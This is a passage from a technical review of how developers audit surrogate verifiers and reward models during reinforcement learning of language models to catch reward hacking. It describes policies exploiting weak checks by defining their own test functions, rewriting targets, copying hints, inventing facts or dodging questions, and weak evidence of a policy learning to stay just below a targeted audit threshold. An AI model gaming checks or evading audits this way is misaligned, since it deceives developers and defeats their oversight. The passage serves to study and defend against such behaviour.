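Audits can estimate the pass rate well and still miss a new exploit. If an exploit appears in 1% of the outputs that the surrogate accepts, the chance that 300 random audits of accepted outputs all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An exploit in 0.1% of accepted outputs takes about 3,000 audits to find with the same reliability.

The chance of missing an exploit also depends on which outputs the developer samples. If they draw the 300 audits from all outputs and the surrogate accepts 32%, only about 96 of the audits cover accepted outputs. The chance of missing the 1% exploit is then about 38%.

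Rare exploits matter because training can make them common. Repeated audits are more likely to catch one as it spreads. If an exploit grows from 1% to 2%, 4% and then 8% of accepted outputs, and the developer audits 30 accepted outputs at each stage, the chance that all four audits miss it is about 1%. By the last audit, however, training has already reinforced the exploit many times.

To recognize an exploit, someone also has to notice that several false positives share a feature. Half of the outputs the surrogate above accepts are wrong anyway, so a single example of the exploit wouldn't stand out.

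Developers can also search for exploits. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers designed to fool a checker and compared the checker's verdicts with those of a stricter version. Ray's automatic search, guided only by the rewards, found an exploit in a deliberately faulty maths checker within four attempts in all 100 trials. The search drew on a prepared set of answer templates, so finding an exploit in a real system may take much longer.

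To test a learned surrogate in a similar way, a developer can take patches that fail the tests, add confident comments or harmless extra code, and see whether the surrogate's score rises. These edits don't change what the program does, so the patches still fail and there is no need to rerun the tests. This method only covers tricks that somebody thinks to try, whereas random audits can reveal unexpected ones.

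### Two older rules for when to run the real check

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. To design a turbine blade, they may use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best designs in a generation and varies them to make the next. Simulating the airflow around one design can take over ten hours, so engineers fit an approximate model to earlier results. Jin warns in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (2005) that an algorithm guided only by this model is very likely to settle on a false optimum, a design that is best according to the model but not according to the simulation.

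The remedy is evolution control, which means running the real simulation on some of the designs. Engineers can simulate a few designs in every generation, either a random sample or the ones the surrogate rates highest. They can also simulate a whole generation at intervals. For a language-model policy, the equivalents are running the real check on some rollouts at every training step or on all rollouts at occasional steps.

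A fixed schedule doesn't account for the model's accuracy, which may vary across the search. Jin reports that fixed intervals can make the search oscillate when the model's errors are large. *Approximate fitness functions*, a patent on evolution control, therefore has the algorithm run the real evaluation more often when the model is less accurate on the current generation. For a surrogate verifier, this means basing the audit rate on its accuracy on recent outputs rather than on the original test set.

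Trust regions limit how far the search can move before the next real check. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (1998), let the optimizer improve a design with the approximate model, but only within a certain distance of the current design. They then evaluate the new design with the real function and calculate:

ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

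The distance the optimizer may move shrinks if the ratio of real to predicted improvement is below about 0.10 and grows if the ratio is above about 0.75. The optimizer keeps the new design only if it improves the real function. For example, if a surrogate predicts that the next stage of training will raise the pass rate by 20 points, a real gain of 1 point would call for an earlier audit next time, while a gain of 16 points would allow a longer stage.

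The rule doesn't shrink the region when the real improvement is larger than predicted, because an underestimate still points the search in the right direction.

Alexandrov and colleagues prove that their method reaches a point where the real function is flat, such as a local optimum, but the proof doesn't carry over directly to training language models. It requires the approximate model to match the real function's value and slope at the current design, and a surrogate for a test suite isn't guaranteed to do so. Audits also give only a noisy estimate of improvement. With 400 random audits before and after a stage of training, the measured gain has a standard error of about 3 points. If the predicted gain is only 4 points, the ratio of measured to predicted gain has a standard error of about 0.7, so the developer can learn almost nothing from it.

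### Refitting the surrogate on audited outputs

Each audit also produces a new label for training the surrogate. Reddy and Karmakar tested whether these labels help on their small program-writing tasks, where a simple formula scores programs by the operations they contain. In each of ten rounds, they sampled 512 programs per task, executed the 32 with the highest predicted scores, and refitted the formula with the results added to its training data. The true score of the top program rose from 0.154 to 0.306, whereas without refitting it fell from 0.154 to 0.125.

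The drop with the frozen formula may be due to chance because, as Reddy and Karmakar describe the procedure, only the random sample of programs changes between rounds in that version. The improvement with refitting is better established because it recurred in the larger version of the test. The simple formulas reached 0.312 with refitting and 0.180 without it, and the stronger verifiers reached 0.358 with refitting and 0.272 without it.

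On the small tasks, executing and labelling 150 programs selected by the formula improved later selection more than labelling 1,500 random ones. The formula's errors on high-scoring programs are the ones that affect the result, and labelling those programs corrects them. But this advantage disappeared when Reddy and Karmakar used a single verifier for many problems with human-written Python code, where 720 random labels worked slightly better than 720 labels on selected programs. They tested two possible explanations and ruled out both.

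Labels collected for refitting are not suitable for measuring the pass rate, because the 32 highest-scoring programs don't represent the other 480 and the formulas for correcting a pass rate require random audits. A developer can get labels for both purposes by auditing all of the top 32 and a random tenth of the rest, about 80 programs in total. Each audited program from the lower-scoring group then counts ten times in the estimate of the pass rate.

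Recalibrating the surrogate's scores doesn't replace refitting it. Reddy and Karmakar adjusted a language-model judge's scores to match real test results. The average error fell by 30%, but the adjustment kept the scores in the same order, so the judge still chose the same programs. The judge usually scored programs too low, so the adjustment raised most scores, including those of bad programs the judge had already overrated. For the worst of these, the average overestimate grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

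Refitting also helped during reinforcement learning. Reddy and Karmakar repeated the MBPP experiment in which a frozen reward model had led to useless short answers, but this time they executed 10% of the rollouts and refitted the reward model every 25 steps. After 400 steps, the policy scored 0.397 on the real tests, compared with 0.063 with the frozen reward model and 0.460 with real tests as the reward. When they refitted the reward model on a language model's judgements instead of test results, the policy scored 0.288. These judgements differed from the real scores by 0.32 on average. Each figure comes from a single run.

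The audits were less successful at warning when the reward model was overrating the policy. Reddy and Karmakar expected the model's average error on audited outputs to be largest when it was overrating the policy most, but across 15 refits the rank correlation between average error and overrating was only 0.06. This is possibly because their measure counted scores that were too low as much as scores that were too high. If outputs are audited at random, a developer can estimate the overrating directly by subtracting the average real score from the average predicted score.

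## Correcting rewards with a limited number of real checks

Audits can measure a policy's pass rate, supply labels for refitting a surrogate, and correct the policy's rewards. When a real check finds that the surrogate accepted a wrong output, the developer can lower that output's reward before the policy learns from it.

A developer who can't check every output has to decide which ones to check and what reward to give the errors those checks catch. Three papers from September and October 2026 tested different approaches. In each, a weak check scores every output and a more trustworthy check is run on some of them. In two of the papers, "hack" means any wrong output that the weak check accepts, even an ordinary mistake.

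### Why the training record isn't enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, without any real checks, no method can in general find hacks by looking for suspicious patterns in the outputs and rewards. Suppose that a weak check accepts both answer A and answer B to a question. A may be correct and B a hack, or the other way round. The check gives the same rewards either way, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. A program that reads only this record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

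By the same argument, the record isn't enough to tell whether there are any hacks. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct answers. An adjustment that makes B less likely and A more likely helps in one case and does harm in the other. Penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point have the same limitation, because they use no information about which answers are correct.

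The proofs rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is, but some monitors may still work on some tasks. For example, a developer who knows that a patch shouldn't delete the failing test can catch this hack without running anything.

Without a correction, hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, so training can favor whichever is more common. Moya and colleagues show this for a single question with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer. If the hack starts out more common than the correct answer, the policy samples it more often, so training reinforces it more often and the gap grows. In simulations with more questions and answers, correctness rose throughout when hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. This is a reason to start auditing before hacks become common.

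### What reward a caught hack should get

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving a caught hack the same reward as an output that failed the weak check can be too mild a correction for GRPO. It proposes a reward of 2b − a instead, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing. This is as far below b as a is above it.

The table gives the advantages for two groups of four outputs with a = 1 and b = 0, so that 2b − a = −1. In one group, the only output that passes the weak check is a hack, while in the other a correct output also passes.

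| Reward for the hack | Hack and three failures: hack | Hack and three failures: each failure | Correct output, hack and two failures: correct output | Correct output, hack and two failures: hack | Correct output, hack and two failures: each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not caught) | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 (b) | 0 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| −1 (2b − a) | −1.73 | +0.58 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

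In the group without a correct output, a reward of b makes all four rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the audit. The penalty of 2b − a exactly reverses the original advantages, which teaches the policy to avoid the hack. When the group contains a correct output, a reward of b is enough to give the hack a negative advantage. The stronger penalty therefore matters most on problems the policy can't yet solve.

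In the group without a correct output, the penalty has the side effect of giving the ordinary failures a positive advantage of 0.58, although they are no more correct than the hack.

The exact size of the penalty matters less than the formula implies. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so any reward below b has practically the same effect in a group whose passes are all hacks. In one run where 2b − a was −2.5, a milder penalty of −0.25 also suppressed hacking.

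### Checking the groups with the fewest passes

Li and colleagues next considered which outputs to check. With the GRPO formula, if k of a group's K outputs pass the weak check, each passing output gets an advantage of √((K − k) / k). In a group of 16, that advantage is 3.87 if one output passes, 1.73 if four pass and 0.58 if 12 pass. An uncaught hack therefore does the most damage when few other outputs in its group pass. Such groups also need the fewest real checks, since only passing outputs have to be checked.

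The rule sorts the groups in a batch by number of passes and checks whole groups, fewest passes first, until the budget runs out. For example, if three groups have 1, 3 and 8 passes and the developer can check a third of all passes, the budget is four checks, which covers the first two groups.

The researchers prove that this order minimizes the total advantage that hacks receive in a batch. The proof covers schemes that check whole groups, choose them by number of passes and use a fixed penalty. It also assumes that a check is worth no more in a group with many passes than in one with few.

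One experiment tested the rule on a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters that writes solutions to LeetCode programming problems. The weak check has a loophole because the grader will use a solution's own function for running the tests if the solution defines one. The real check always runs the problem's own tests. The policy had already learned to use the loophole, and 24.2% of its outputs were hacks. Training continued for 40 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step, or 10,240 outputs in all.

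| Passes checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps | Real checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 0 |
| A third, single passes at random | 2b − a | 45.6–55.8% | About 2,650 |
| A third, whole groups at random | 2b − a | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| A third, fewest passes first | 2b − a | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | b | 46.4% | 3,348 |
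| Eight groups with the fewest passes | 2b − a | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| All | b | 3.1% | 5,161 |

The ranges cover three runs, and the other rows are single runs. With the same penalty, checking groups in random order barely slowed the hacking, while checking the groups with the fewest passes first almost eliminated it. The successful runs used about half as many checks, partly because the budget was a share of the passes and there were fewer passes once the hacks had gone.

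Both choices mattered. When a caught hack earned b, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes was no better than checking eight random ones. In three further runs, the researchers checked every pass. When caught hacks earned b, 1.4 to 21.1% of outputs were still hacks at the end, compared with none under the stronger penalty. One likely reason is that some solutions define their own test function but also solve the problem. These count as correct and earn the full reward, which reinforces the habit of defining a test function.

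Removing the hacks didn't noticeably improve the policy's programming. Policies trained with the fewest-passes rule had hacks in at most 0.3% of their answers, compared with 49 to 62% for policies trained with random groups, but both solved about the same share of new problems.

The rule also needs enough checks to work. Checking 20% of passes was enough in two runs, but when only 10% were checked, hacks still made up 40 to 45% of outputs at the end. With so few checks, the penalties couldn't outweigh the rewards for uncaught hacks. Multiplying the corrections by 3.1 made checking 10% enough in one run.

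To predict whether a scheme would work, the researchers calculated the total advantage that hacks would receive under it, using the starting policy's outputs on about 1,000 problems. They predicted that training would suppress hacking if the total was negative and that hacking would persist if it was positive. These predictions were correct in 33 of 39 runs. But the outputs for one set of 1,000 problems included 5,250 passes, and each needed a real check, so the forecast can require more checks than the training run.

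### Random audits with larger penalties

Checking the groups with the fewest passes leaves many hacks in other groups unpunished. Inverse-probability weighting avoids this bias. The developer checks each pass at random with probability p and enlarges the penalty to make up for the passes that went unchecked. If a hack would get the reward c in a full audit, a caught hack now gets:

a + (c − a) / p

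With a = 1, c = −1 and p = 0.25, a caught hack gets a reward of −7. The average reward for a hack is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−7) = −1, the same as under a full audit.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation spoils this. Suppose a group contains two hacks and two failures, and the audit catches one hack. The rewards are −7 for the caught hack, 1 for the uncaught hack and 0 for each failure, which give advantages of −1.72, +0.78 and +0.47 respectively. The uncaught hack has the highest advantage in the group. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because no advantage in a group of four can fall below −1.73. Averaged over all results of the random audit, the hacks in this group get an advantage of +0.32, whereas a full audit would give them −1.

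Li and colleagues tested the method on Countdown-Code, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy writes the target into its own solution file, so it can pass the weak check by changing the target. The real check uses the original numbers and target. With the division by standard deviation, 19.1% of outputs were still hacks at the end of training. Without the division, weighted audits reduced hacks to 0.8%.

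Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed another solution in a blog post about coding agents. Their method selects groups at random, checks them in full, and calculates how much the checks change each group's advantages. It then divides that change by the audit probability. Because this weighting comes after the division by standard deviation, the average update matches the one from auditing every group.

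In the next table, the figures for hacks and checks come from one run of each method. The accuracy differences cover three runs, except for random groups with a fixed penalty, which had one run.

| Method in Countdown-Code | Hacks in the last ten steps | Real checks used | Accuracy on new problems, compared with fewest passes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 0.1% | 1,403 | – |
| Random groups, fixed penalty | 50.1% | 2,368 | −5.3 points |
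| Random passes, weighted penalty | 0.8% | 1,341 | −6.1 to −11.8 points |
| Random groups, weighted advantages | 2.2% | 1,429 | −8.0 to −11.5 points |
| All passes | 0.1% | 5,089 | −2.2 to +2.1 points |

Both weighted methods suppressed hacking but produced less accurate policies. They are designed to produce the same average update as a full audit, which did as well as the fewest-passes rule, so that target doesn't explain the lower accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the corrections and the way the methods distribute their checks. In one run, raising the probability of checking groups with few passes recovered 6.8 points of the lost accuracy. However, choosing those probabilities took 5,250 real checks that the budget didn't include.

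A better way to choose which outputs to check could eliminate many more checks. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies how to choose which prompts get true labels when the rest get labels derived from the policy's own answers. Li and colleagues adapted its criterion to check the groups whose advantages would change most. Their version suppressed hacking with 648 checks instead of 1,403, but it used the true labels to choose the groups, and a developer wouldn't have those labels. A surrogate that could predict its own errors might achieve part of this reduction.

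### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues leave the rewards alone and change the policy's update. Their method, projected audit correction (PAC), estimates two directions in which the policy's parameters could move. Direction g increases the share of outputs that the weak check accepts. Direction h increases the share of hacks, and PAC estimates it from the hacks that random audits catch, again weighted by the audit probability. PAC then subtracts a multiple of this vector from the update:

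h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) × g

The second term removes the part of h that points along g. A small step against the remaining vector should therefore leave the acceptance rate unchanged. Every accepted output is either correct or a hack, so if hacks become rarer and acceptance stays the same, correct outputs must become more common.

This argument requires a weak check that never rejects a correct output. The proof that PAC reduces hacks also assumes exact gradients, audits that cover every hack the policy produces, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the pull towards hacks. In practice, all of these conditions hold only approximately, so the researchers tested PAC on a language model.

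The policy was Qwen2 with half a billion parameters. It had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a 12-digit answer. The weak check was a rule that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint was a hack. Training lasted 20 rounds, with these average results over five runs:

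| Method | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| PAC | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| PAC | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| PAC | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Subtracting h without the projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Subtracting h without the projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

GRPO alone raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% while almost eliminating correct answers. Full auditing instead raised correctness from 30.5% to 97.2%. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs reduced the average number of audits per run from 292.6 to 72.0 and lowered correctness by only 2 points.

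So few audits were probably enough because the policy could already do the task. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained it on examples of both correct solutions and copied hints. In a run of just 320 outputs, it only had to learn from the audits which of these two behaviours to use. A coding agent that can't yet fix a bug has much more to learn.

With the projection, PAC improved faster, reaching 85.0% correct answers after five rounds compared with 65.6% for subtracting h directly, but the simpler method finished slightly ahead at every audit rate. Li and colleagues also tried PAC on Countdown-Code, where they had to adapt it because the original version ruined the policy within one step. The adapted version failed too, with hacks rising to 64.8% of outputs, compared with 15.2% without the projection. This result tests PAC's general approach rather than the exact method.

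### Fines for exploiting a learned reward model

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) audited a learned weak check. Their policy, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters that answers general requests, got its reward from a reward model built on the same base model. For the more trustworthy check, they averaged the scores of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold model played this role, no audit involved running a test, simulation or proof check.

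The paper takes its terms from economics, where rent-seeking means gaining income without creating value. An output's rent is its score from the small reward model minus its gold score, both in standard deviations. Without audits, 41% of the rise in the small model's score during training had no matching rise in the gold score, which levelled off but didn't collapse.

Policies learned different habits from different reward models. Policies trained with the Qwen-based reward model invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97 to 100% of test questions. Policies trained with a Llama-based one avoided answering 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions, depending on the policy. Both habits work on many different prompts, like the trigger words in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

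An audited output gets its gold score as the reward, minus a fine if its rent exceeds a tolerance:

reward = gold score − F × max(0, rent − tolerance)

Wang and colleagues set the tolerance so that a tenth of the starting policy's outputs exceeded it.

An experiment used this rule to test the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which deterrence depends on the expected fine, which is the chance of being caught (p) times the size of the fine (F). If this were true of policies, a developer could save checks by auditing very rarely and setting enormous fines. The experiment compared three audit rates with the same expected fine, p × F = 1.

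To see what this does to the rewards, take an output with a score of 2.5 from the small reward model and a gold score of 0.5, and suppose that the tolerance is 1. Its rent of 2 exceeds the tolerance by 1. The last column of the table gives the actual results, measured by how often two other language models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's:

| Outputs audited | F | Example: reward if audited | Example: average reward | Measured win rate |
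|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.50 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | −49.5 | 1.46 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | −19.5 | 1.40 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | −4.5 | 1.10 | 71.4% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval: 1.6 to 6.5 points). Nearly all of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, so the extra audits at 20% added very little.

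Auditing 2% of outputs reduced exploitation, in that the share of the small model's score gain without a matching gold gain fell from 41% to 20%. But the gold score hardly changed, so the policy mostly earned less undeserved reward without writing better answers.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. Their training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a huge penalty produces a huge negative advantage. The most extreme advantage was −28.7 at the 2% audit rate and −7.5 at 20%, so a few penalized outputs could dominate an update.

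The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of audit frequency, though, because an audit also replaces the small model's score with the gold score. More frequent audits give the policy better information, which is why the average rewards in the example differ. To separate the two effects, the researchers audited 5% of outputs without fines and got a win rate of 68.0%. Fines therefore account for about two-thirds of the gain at that rate. The researchers didn't repeat this test at 20%, where the better information might matter more.

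### Targeted audits and how a policy might avoid them

Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, checking an output whenever the small reward model scored it much higher than another small reward model from a different family did. They set the threshold to audit 5% of the starting policy's outputs, but the two models disagreed more as the policy changed, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. A developer with a fixed budget would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

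Targeted audits achieved a win rate of 73.1%, second only to auditing everything (75.7%). The researchers conclude that random audits are just as efficient, because random audits at 5% raised the win rate by 0.28 points per thousand audits and targeted ones raised it by 0.26.

This understates the case for targeting, because extra random audits quickly become less useful. Random audits at 20% used 2.4 times as many checks as the targeted audits and still had a lower win rate. But the targeted audits checked more outputs than planned while F stayed at 20, so the policy also faced more fines. The targeted audits' advantage over random audits at 5% was 2.3 points, and its 95% interval includes zero.

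If audits follow a predictable rule, the policy can learn to avoid them. Wang and colleagues checked for this by counting outputs whose disagreement scores fell just below the audit threshold, much as tax researchers look for people who report incomes just below a threshold. They found 3.7% more than expected, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for this difference also includes zero, so the result is only weak evidence of avoidance.

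### From cheap audits to costly execution

The three papers tested small policies, and their audits were cheap enough to run in large numbers:

| | Li and colleagues | Moya and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check | Tests that the policy can replace or alter | Rule that reads two of 12 digits | Learned reward model |
| More trustworthy check | Original tests or exact arithmetic | Comparison with the full answer | Two larger learned reward models |
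| Policy size (parameters) | 3 and 4 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Outputs per run | 10,240 | 320 | 307,200 |
| Checks per run with partial audits | About 1,300 to 2,700 in the main comparisons | 72 at the lowest rate | About 6,100 to 61,400 |

None of these experiments combined a learned surrogate with audits by execution. The LeetCode experiment comes closest in its auditing, because its real check runs code, but its weak check fails through a single known loophole. The reward models are more like learned surrogates, because their errors are varied and not deliberately designed, but their audits measure only how well a policy satisfies two larger models.

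Random audits with fixed penalties failed in LeetCode, but random audits helped in the other two papers. The size of the correction probably explains the difference. In LeetCode, two-thirds of the passes went unchecked, and the penalty was not raised to compensate. Moya and colleagues divide by the audit probability and make each correction at least as large as the ordinary update, and Wang and colleagues raise the penalty as audits become rarer. But the lower accuracy in Countdown-Code and the poor result from 2% audits suggest that large, rare corrections also make training noisier. When few audits are possible, choosing carefully which outputs to audit looks safer than using very large penalties.

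If each check took ten minutes, the 1,350 or so in a successful LeetCode run would take 225 hours of machine time, and Wang and colleagues' 15,360 audits at the 5% rate would take 2,560 hours. If each audit required a nine-hour machine-learning experiment, even Moya and colleagues' 72 would take 648 hours. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested a real check that is resource-intensive or makes mistakes.

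A surrogate also rejects some correct outputs, but Li and colleagues' and Moya and colleagues' methods never check rejected outputs. A developer would need to use some of the real checks on rejected outputs to correct those errors. Surrogates usually give continuous scores, so counting a group's passes requires a threshold. A developer could instead check the outputs with the largest positive advantages, but none of the three papers tested this. Unlike a confidence gate, this approach could catch an exploit that earns a confident score.

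The fewest-passes rule could also work poorly against an exploit that succeeds on every task. In the LeetCode runs where caught hacks earned b, hacking spread until over 80% of the hacks were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16, which the rule checks last. The stronger penalty prevented this by removing hacks within about ten steps, but those runs started when only a quarter of outputs were hacks.

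The penalty may need to be milder for a surrogate, because many of its false positives are patches that nearly work, rather than behaviour that clearly should be discouraged, such as defining a fake test function. Under a reward of 2b − a, a patch that fails one test out of 50 would receive a lower reward than a patch that crashes immediately if the surrogate accepted the first and rejected the second. A policy trained this way might learn to avoid plausible attempts at hard problems. A developer could penalise only outputs that exploit the surrogate and give ordinary mistakes a reward of b, but someone would have to distinguish the exploits from the mistakes.
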